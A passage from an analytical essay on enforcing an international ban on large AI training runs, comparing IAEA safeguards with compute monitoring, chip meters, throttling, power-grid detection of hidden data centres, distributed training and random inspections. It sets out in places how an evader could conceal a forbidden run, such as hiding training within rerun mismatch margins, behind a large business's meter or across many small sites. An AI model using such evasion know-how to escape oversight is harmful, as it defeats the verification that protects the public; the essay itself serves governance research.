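To judge whether a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists this as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The imaginary plant's error of 80 kg is ten significant quantities of plutonium, so the balance alone can't show that nothing is missing.

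Seals and cameras fill part of this gap. Inspectors measure a container once and seal it, and on the next visit they only have to check the seal. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, inspectors lose that continuity and must measure again.

The IAEA also sets a deadline for noticing a theft, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this deadline determines how often inspectors visit. For a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the deadline is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter.

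IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). They also verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. The IAEA counted over 1,300 facilities and other locations in its 2024 inspections. This work takes surprisingly few people. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which means about 38 were on site on an average day.

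### What the inspectors missed

A balance covers only the material that a state has declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they did not inspect. The programme's discovery led the IAEA to write the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors with this kind of access found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, as the IAEA told its board in June 2025. Weighing material at Iran's declared plants would not have revealed these particles.

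The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls Additional Protocols indispensable for assurance about undeclared material. Even with the access these protocols give, the assurance takes time. For 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use, according to a release reposted by Energy Jobline (2025). Undeclared computing sites raise the same difficulty, and finding them is a separate task from checking declared ones.

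Iran also shows how an inspectorate can lose track of material it once knew about. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) puts the missing stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At that enrichment, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites.

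A declaration is worth little until inspectors have visited the site. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the IAEA admits that it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

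Noticing this failure took no skill, since it only required checking a calendar for a missed inspection, and a much cleverer inspectorate would still have been denied access. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it couldn't rule out that someone had diverted the material (IAEA, 2026).

### The draft agreement's numbers

The training ban drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets limits in arithmetic operations instead of kilograms of uranium. It also prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model (post-training), a limit the earlier summary left out. The table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group allowed outside a monitored facility, would take to reach each limit.

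| Training compute | What happens above it | Time in 16-bit format | Time in 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 15 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The figures in the table are for chips running continuously at half their peak speed. In the 16-bit format, 16 chips then perform 16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10^15, operations per second. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 126 million seconds, or four years. Scher and colleagues use the 8-bit figures and call their assumptions realistic but optimistic.

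They chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025. They didn't expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. They would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

The 10^22 limit exempts small projects. A hobbyist with 16 H100s would have to run them for a week to reach it, which is hard to do by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would also show the enforcer whether algorithms were improving despite the agreement's restrictions on research.

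The post-training limit exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these can be downloaded, so the enforcer can't stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues think it can still stop people from making large changes to them.

That last claim is in tension with the 16-chip line. Scher and colleagues defend the line by noting that a forbidden run would take two years, which is impractically long. But according to the table, the same unmonitored chips could break the post-training limit in 73 days. Their 1,280 gigabytes of memory are too little to retrain every parameter of the largest open models by the usual method, though methods that adjust only a small part of a model need less memory. Scher and colleagues allow that the line may have to come down to eight H100s, but that would only double the time to 146 days.

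Lowering the threshold below 16 chips would also make the enforcer's job harder, and 16 is already ambitious. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

Each government has 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the enforcer certifies that it has been destroyed, so a smuggler can't write off good chips as scrap.

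To start a training run between the two main limits, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The enforcer could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

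The large sites need much closer monitoring than stores of nuclear material. Horinger, the Chinese data centre described earlier, could finish a forbidden run in about seven hours, so monthly inspections, as used for highly enriched uranium, would come far too late. The draft therefore requires continuous checks on how the chips are used, possibly with inspectors on site. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

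Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours at each of 100 data centres would take about 1,000 inspectors, because it takes about five people to fill a post around the clock. The 200 at work at any moment would be more than five times the IAEA's average presence in the field. An AI system that could do this work would be useful even if it were no smarter than the inspectors it replaced.

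### Telling training from running a model

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. After each batch of data, the chips exchange corrections to those numbers and continue from the updated version. Inference, which is running a finished model to produce text or other output, leaves the parameters unchanged. In ordinary use, training therefore creates heavy, regular traffic between chips and a steady, high power draw.

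Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe ways to tell the two apart at a known site. They fit together into a procedure like this:

1. The inspector counts the chips, compares them with the register and installs cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.
2. The operator supplies a log of what every chip did, with enough code and data to repeat the work.
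3. The inspector compares the log with readings of power use and network traffic.
4. A separate computer repeats a random sample of the logged work and checks that the results match.
5. The inspector adds up the chip-hours that the log hasn't explained and works out whether they would be enough for a forbidden run.

The final step is nuclear accounting again, and it has the same problem with measurement errors. A site with 100,000 H100s, running at half speed in the 8-bit format, performs about 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^24 is 0.13 percent of that. An error of 6 percent, which Dean and Larsen thought achievable for their gentler reporting scheme, could hide 46 forbidden runs, and reading power meters more carefully won't reduce the error enough to detect a single one.

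Rerunning random samples of the logged work is much more promising. An evader who wants to stay inconspicuous could train on 130 of the 100,000 chips for the whole quarter and log the work as something else. If the inspector reruns 2,300 randomly chosen pieces of work, each lasting one minute on one chip, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one comes from the hidden run. The reruns take 38 chip-hours, compared with the site's 216 million for the quarter.

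This assumes that repeating a false entry always exposes it, which nobody can yet guarantee. A host might write code or data that passes the check while concealing training. Inference can also give slightly different results when repeated honestly, so the comparison has to allow for some mismatch, and an evader can try to hide training within that margin. The host and the inspector must both trust the computer that repeats the work, but the host fears theft of its models and the inspector fears a rigged machine. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared computing infrastructure "a tall order".

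They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Suppose the slow link carries one megabyte per second. The group could then send out 100,000 tokens (word fragments) every second. But one set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. Since training involves many thousands of such exchanges, such groups couldn't usefully train a model together.

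A slow cable works whatever the operator writes in its log, and the inspector only has to check that nobody has replaced it. But the groups have to be small enough for the ban being enforced. At the speeds assumed above, 128 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in 91 days. Groups of 16 would need two years, as in the table, but splitting a site that finely would make it less efficient at running very large models.

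Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model learns from its own attempts at solving problems. It may spend most of its time producing those attempts, which closely resembles serving customers. The updated parameters still have to reach every group, so a slow link in both directions would delay a run spread across a site. Within a single group, the inspector would have to rely on the log and the repeated samples. New methods that compress the corrections or exchange them less often would weaken the limit further, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods as one of the core difficulties of verification.

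### Six ways to catch the same lie

Any one of these checks might fail, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually reveal a violation without the others. Three of them use equipment:

- security features inside the chips record what the chips have done
- devices on the network cables intercept the data that chips exchange
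- sensors measure physical signals such as power use, and secure computers compare them with the declared work

The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These could start fairly soon because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They also expect that evaders could get around the equipment until researchers have made substantial progress on it.

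If the six layers were independent and each missed a violation 30 percent of the time, all six would miss it only 0.07 percent of the time. The three human layers alone would miss it 2.7 percent of the time. Both figures are too low if one trick can defeat several layers at once. A government that staffs a secret project with a few dozen loyal people weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and a supplier that tampers with both chips and sensors weakens the layers that rely on them.

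Baker and colleagues were also concerned with larger violations, involving thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the ban's limit. Their scheme would therefore need to be much more sensitive, and more intrusive, to enforce this ban. They left out smaller projects to protect privacy and avoid hindering innovation.

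The human layers are the hardest for an inspector. An interviewer has to decide whether a nervous engineer is lying, frightened of her employer or unused to interviews, while a device on a network cable can keep making the same comparison.

### Limits built into chips

Some proposals would put part of the enforcer inside the chip. A chip with a built-in limit follows a fixed rule, such as "stop when the licence expires". It never chooses among plans, so it exerts no optimization pressure in the sense used for the quantilizer. Its designers may have to think very hard, but they can do that before anyone switches the chip on.

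The simplest such mechanism is a meter that counts operations. In one design, about 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would each track a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the case easier to protect but notes that it creates a single point of failure. H100s also already have counters for debugging that would be cheap to adapt, but these offer the weakest protection against a determined host because people can reach them through the chip's firmware.

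A meter counts operations but doesn't show what they were for. One H100 serving customers at half speed in the 8-bit format performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 32 chips operating legally would reach 10^24 in a year. A rule that shut down any group of chips at that total would stop permitted work everywhere. Meters are more useful for checking that an operator's log covers everything its chips did.

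Licences could deal with a host that shuts inspectors out. A licensed chip would stop working once its licence expired, whereas Iran's uranium remains usable without inspectors. The enforcer could renew licences only while the seals are intact and inspectors have access. At a site like Horinger, the licences would have to last less than seven hours, or the host could expel the inspectors and complete a forbidden run before its licences expired. Renewal would therefore have to be automatic, and a fault in the licensing system could shut down data centres that hospitals rely on.

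An authority that can switch off every large data centre has an alarming amount of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through such a system. This would make abuse harder, but it would also let each party block a justified shutdown.

Location checks use the speed of light. A chip receives a message from a server at a known place and sends back a reply signed with a secret key. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 km from the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The check otherwise suits a mild enforcer, which only has to compare a time with a limit, and it would help with the random audits that Belfield proposed.

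Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 such mechanisms, including some that rely on records kept outside the chip. It rates them on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering work but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but without a working prototype) and "speculative". It rates simple monitoring methods as much closer to deployment than strong ones.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
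|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Currently deployable | Miss privately owned chips and customers who use several companies |
| Software that classifies work as training or something else | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against others | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work between companies |
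| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Can't separate training from, say, climate simulation |
| Meters on chips | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |

According to Ansari, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work started now, the mechanisms would be in enough chips between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the separate processor could be ready in less than two years and could then be added to chips already in use, of which there are millions.

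Throttling slows a chip down without switching it off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani restricted parts of a simulated Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. They tested the effect on two stages of running a language model: reading the user's prompt and writing the answer token by token.

Cutting the chip's shared cache, a store of fast memory, to an eighth of its capacity reduced performance in reading prompts by as much as 80 percent but hardly affected writing answers. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance in writing answers by 80 percent and had almost no effect on reading prompts. The four controls that Ma and Forzani selected needed fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops (one-bit memory cells), a negligible addition. After a control was changed, the chip's speed settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles,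 less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

These are good results for slowing a run, but the ban needs a way to stop one. An 80 percent cut makes work take five times as long. At the speeds assumed earlier, ten thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so with that cut they would need about six days. The enforcer would have more time to investigate, but the run could still finish.

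The difference between reading a prompt and writing a response may be more useful. Training involves large multiplications much like those for reading a prompt, so a smaller cache might slow training while leaving much of the work for customers unaffected. Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, so they didn't test this. They also assume that an attacker can't alter the chip, which is reasonable for a runaway AI model or a small company but optimistic for a government with its own chip laboratories. Ansari argues for holding the mechanism to the IAEA's standard for seals, under which the host may be able to break it but not without leaving evidence.

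### What a checklist can handle

An inspector who follows a checklist can do any job in which the host has little control over the evidence. These jobs include counting chips, checking serial numbers and seals, measuring the speed of a cable, timing a location signal, choosing at random which work to repeat, and adding up the chip-hours.

The inspector's difficult jobs are those that require interpreting what the host has written or said. For example, checking whether training code uses only approved techniques is hard because a skilled programmer can disguise one technique as another. To avoid relying on judgement, the inspector could reject any code that doesn't match an approved template, but developers would lose a lot of flexibility and the templates themselves would need careful vetting.

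The draft agreement uses a similar rule for chips. If the enforcer can't be sure that their use is legal, the operator must turn them off, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. The rule works best when such doubts are rare. It spares the inspector from outwitting the host, because the host must provide convincing evidence or lose the use of its chips.

False alarms might be common. Ansari reports that software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy in tests with cooperative operators. Suppose a site runs 10,000 permitted jobs a day and the software wrongly flags 5 percent of them. The inspector then has 500 false alarms every day, and turning off the chips each time would make the site useless. Someone has to ask the operator for explanations instead, and an operator hiding a forbidden run will have prepared one that sounds routine.

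A little optimization doesn't help much in detecting a well-prepared lie. If ordinary inspectors detect one time in 20, a quantilizer that selects from the best quarter of their actions would do so at most one time in five. Repeating the suspicious job on a trusted computer is usually better than questioning the operator more cleverly. If the job can't be repeated, a mild enforcer should pass the case to people.

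People should also decide on exemptions. The draft lets the enforcer's director allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, subject to a veto by the United States or China. A host that wants to train a general model has an incentive to describe it as a medical one. Checking that description requires predicting what the finished model will be able to do, which Scher and colleagues concede nobody can do with confidence.

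Finally, somebody has to write the checklist and find its weaknesses before evaders do. Baker and colleagues want companies and intelligence agencies to attack the proposed mechanisms for this reason. This work requires an intensive search for ways to evade the checks, possibly with help from very capable AI systems, but it can take place in a test facility with no authority over anyone's data centre. The inspectors would receive only the revised checklist, after people had read it.

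## Finding undeclared computing

The checks at a declared site only work if the enforcer knows where the site is. An evader can avoid them all by leaving the site off the register, so the enforcer also has to look for undeclared computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail. They asked what happens to each part of an enforcer's job as a forbidden run needs less computing power. Tracking new chips and supervising known sites becomes more expensive, because more people could break the rule, but inspectors still know where the chips are. Hidden sites become harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and below some size they have no visible signs that distinguish them.

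### What the chip count leaves open

The enforcer can begin by subtracting the chips with known owners from the total produced. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced, of which Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.12 million of the remaining chips are in China, and roughly 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

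An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has also catalogued large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, and the buildings it identified hold only 15 percent of the chips. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more of them.

The million missing chips set an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but this limit is almost useless for enforcing the training ban. If the chips performed like H100s running at half speed in the 8-bit format, together they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 minutes. The gap is also big enough to include all 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

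Subtraction is more useful for keeping undeclared computing from growing. If the enforcer controls the supply of new chips, it only has to search for chips already hidden when the agreement began.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

From above, a data centre is a plain building with unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how that equipment changes with size.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
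|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Very good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd for a building of about 2,000 square metres | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Very poor |

The main evidence for the 10,000 threshold comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, which looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognized every data centre above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four of the smaller ones. That is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

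There are also far more facilities that resemble a small site than a large one. According to one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Anyone looking for a hidden site of 100 chips would have to distinguish it from those data centres and from millions of other businesses that use as much electricity.

Sites of every size are harder to find if the operator tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think an enforcer could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. The enforcer's choice of tools also depends on the host government. It can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it needs access to airspace to fly aircraft and a cooperative utility to get power records. Against a hostile government, it may have only satellites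 and spies.

This is discouraging for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a site with 100 H100s could reach that limit in about four months and has no distinctive appearance.

### Reading the electricity meters

A site that looks ordinary can still use an unusually large amount of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated how well an enforcer could find undeclared computing in the United States using power data. He focused on the smallest case that matters under the draft agreement, a group of 16 H100s.

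With their servers, those 16 chips draw about 16 kW. Cooling raises the total to about 26 kW, as much as 20 typical American households use. Parshall concludes that a group this size could not plausibly run on a household's meter. It would stand out less among businesses, because about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings draw more than 25 kW on average.

Inspectors can narrow the search by checking how steadily a building uses power. An office or shop uses much less power at night, so its average load is typically about half its peak. A training run continues around the clock, so its average load stays close to its peak. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW and found only six whose average exceeded 90 percent of the peak in a typical month. If the same share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors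 would have about 3,700 to visit. An estimate from a computer model of the national building stock is far lower. Either way, a group of chips with its own meter should be fairly easy to find by dividing average load by peak load.

Utilities already look for suspicious power use. Sacramento's municipal utility gave the police lists of customers whose use exceeded a threshold. By 2023 the threshold had fallen to an average draw of 3.8 kW, according to filings in a lawsuit over the practice. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the theft took place at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the power it sent down each line with the power it billed for. It cut theft by more than 80 percent. The meters seem to account for most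 of the drop, because the line-by-line comparison started late.

That comparison finds only electricity that nobody has paid for, so it misses a training site behind the meter of a larger business that pays its bills. Parshall assumes that the extra load would be noticeable if it exceeded a fifth of the host's usual consumption, so the host must normally use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips. He estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips this way, fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048, and only about 50 industrial plants could hide 20,000.

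These figures are probably too low. In a test on real meter data, a simple alarm for sustained jumps of 20 percent in monthly use missed 17 to 26 percent of the simulated 16-chip sites that it should have caught. Parshall calculates that allowing for these misses would nearly double the number of visits an enforcer needs.

He also tried to detect training from the slight rise and fall in power use with each training step. On some lines the signal was very clear. But with thresholds set to allow one false alarm per line per day, the country's 200,000 local power lines would produce about six million false alarms a month. Until the method improves enormously, it is more useful for checking a suspicious building than for searching a country.

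The meter readings also have to be trustworthy. Parshall considers only a government searching its own territory with data it trusts, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government that runs both the hidden project and the electricity company can falsify the readings.

### One run at many sites

Sixteen chips would be a modest danger if they could never train a model together with chips at other sites. In ordinary training they cannot, because an internet connection is much too slow for the updates that chips exchange. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine the copies by exchanging compressed updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the participants in one internet-based run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

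*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how large a training run could become this way. The scenario is a well-funded developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second (an ordinary broadband speed) and has two years to finish while the authorities actively search.

The two-year limit rests on the argument that, if chips, methods and budgets keep improving, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started a very long run. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Rahman assumes that a treaty would hold these to 6, 50 and 3 percent, which gives about 740 days. At recent growth rates, the limit would be about four and a half months.

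His simulator looks for the cheapest arrangement that reaches each size. The last column shows the size of a normal single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent single-site run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (as used for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
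| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Distributed training wastes little computing in small runs but a great deal in large ones. Each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, or share one over a slow connection, so the developer trains a model that is too small for the amount of computing used. Averaging many copies that have drifted apart wastes more. At 10^26 FLOP, about four-fifths of the computing is wasted in these two ways.

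The top of the table is much better supported than the bottom. The largest published run that used these methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the ban's limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times as large. Rahman fitted his efficiency estimates to experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and he assumes that the developer never runs out of good training data. But the methods are improving, and a newer result did better than he had originally assumed in some respects.

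A year earlier, Kryś and colleagues were less worried about what this means for governance. They expected distributed methods to make hidden runs harder to detect and to help developers split work among cloud companies. But they stressed that these methods change how developers arrange their chips, not how many they need, so export controls would still matter and companies with huge data centres would stay ahead.

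Rahman's figures support the claim about chips. A distributed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as one at a single site. But even if big companies stay ahead as predicted, the training ban sets a fixed limit, so its enforcer still has to worry about anyone with $1.6 million.

Kryś and colleagues also distinguish *distributed* training, in which one organization controls all the sites, from *decentralised* training, in which volunteers contribute their own machines and nobody is in charge. A decentralised run would be hard for an enforcer to stop, but it might be easy to detect, since a project that recruits strangers has to advertise.

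Rahman concludes that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient, but that chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make distributed training detectable again. He also wants the registration rule to count memory as well as computing speed, which would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because encryption hides the content and the amount of traffic is unremarkable.

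Whistleblowing looks promising against a scattered project, since every extra site needs people to install and repair its equipment. Suppose one person at each site knows what is going on, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it. The chance of at least one report over two years is then 93 percent with 130 sites and 4 percent with two. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work well against private groups and poorly against governments.

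### Inspecting at random

Spreading a run across many sites makes each site harder to notice, but it also gives an inspector more chances to find one. Suppose an enforcer has a list of 1,000 candidate sites, 50 of which are secretly taking part in a forbidden run. The enforcer doesn't know which 50, so it picks sites to inspect at random.

The first visit finds no illicit site with probability 950/1,000. If it finds none, the second also finds none with probability 949/999, the third with probability 948/998, and so on. After 57 visits, the product of these fractions is just under 0.05, so the enforcer has a 95 percent chance of having found at least one illicit site. If the list contains only one illicit site, the chance of finding it equals the share of the list visited, so the enforcer needs 950 visits for the same 95 percent chance.

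| Illicit sites among 1,000 | Random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |

Like the random audits of registered chips, this method needs no strategy and has no score that an evader could manipulate. Comparing a million hiding places doesn't help an evader if all of them are on the list, because each is equally likely to be picked next. The drawback is that many visits will be to people who have done nothing wrong.

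Parshall applied the same reasoning to his 235,000 possible hosts. If a run uses S sites among N candidates, the number of random visits needed for a chance g of finding at least one is approximately

N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

where d is the chance that a visit to an illicit site actually uncovers it. The table assumes g = 0.95 and d = 1 and spreads the visits over two years. Parshall calculated the first three rows. The last applies his formula to the two sites in Rahman's cheapest run at the ban's limit.

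| Training compute | 16-chip sites | Random inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |

OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would therefore be quite manageable within the United States. The actual ban would need three times as many inspections as OSHA makes, and a worldwide list would be longer still. Rahman reports that the United States and Russia made 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022.

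Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 would take 131 sites, far fewer than Rahman's 4,706. He used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed connections ten times as fast and chips with as much memory as the evader wants. With 131 sites, the enforcer would need 2,649 random visits a year instead of about 75, and the evader's hardware would cost about $105 million instead of $3.8 billion at Rahman's prices. A prudent enforcer should plan for the smaller number of sites.

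Finishing sooner doesn't help the evader much. To finish in six months instead of two years, it needs about four times as many sites. The enforcer then has a quarter of the time but needs only about a quarter of the visits, so its yearly workload stays roughly the same. This doesn't hold when the run needs only one or two sites. For example, a single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. Parshall's figures imply about 21,000 possible hosts for a group that size, and the enforcer would have to visit nearly all of them within those three months.

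### What defeats random inspection

The calculation fails if the illicit sites aren't on the list. If the list omits 25 of the 50 illicit sites in the earlier example, the same 57 visits have a 77 percent chance of finding one. If it omits all 50, no number of visits to listed sites will find one. A list made from electricity records leaves out any site with its own generator, and a dishonest government can leave out whatever it wants. Making the list therefore takes thought, even though choosing sites from it doesn't.

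Inspectors also have to get in and recognize what they see. If half of the visits to illicit sites fail, because the operator had warning or the inspector overlooked the chips, the chance in the example again falls to about 77 percent. Parshall's remedy is to double the number of visits. That works if each failure is bad luck, but a site that fools one inspector will probably fool the next one too. (Parshall describes his appendices, which contain these corrections, as "mass-produced claudeslop". They deserve some caution, though the inspection formula is easy to check by hand.)

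An occasional refusal may even help the enforcer, because it can treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion, but a general refusal gives it neither access nor a way to single out suspicious sites. The IAEA has known for well over a year which Iranian sites it wants to visit, and selecting them in random order would not have gained it access to any of them.

Finding one site doesn't necessarily end the run, because some training methods carry on when a few sites drop out. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all 50 sites by luck alone, the enforcer would have to visit 999 of the 1,000. It would do much better to follow the evidence from the first site, such as purchase records, network connections and the people who maintained the equipment. This still takes investigation, but the leads make an ordinary action much more likely to succeed. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across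 all the suspected sites so that the run can't continue at the remaining ones.

### A target that shrinks

So far we have assumed that the forbidden run has a fixed size. But the enforcer cares about computing power because of what people can do with it, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount they need for any given ability.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold each year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that share the same methods but differ in size. Within these families, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's ability by 0.168 points on average.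 Among the leading models from all developers, better methods alone added about 0.297 points a year. Getting the same improvement from compute would have required multiplying it by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 after about 2.6 years (log(100)/log(6)). The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only 12 Llama models, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. They also assumed that progress is equally fast for large and small runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

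| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption for a world that restricts AI research | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | An older estimate that Scher and Thiergart use | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | Top of their range | 1.2 years |

Recent news about Anthropic makes the lower figures harder to rely on for a world without restrictions. The evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR didn't measure the compute needed for a fixed ability, but if efficiency also improved twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take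 about 1.3 years.

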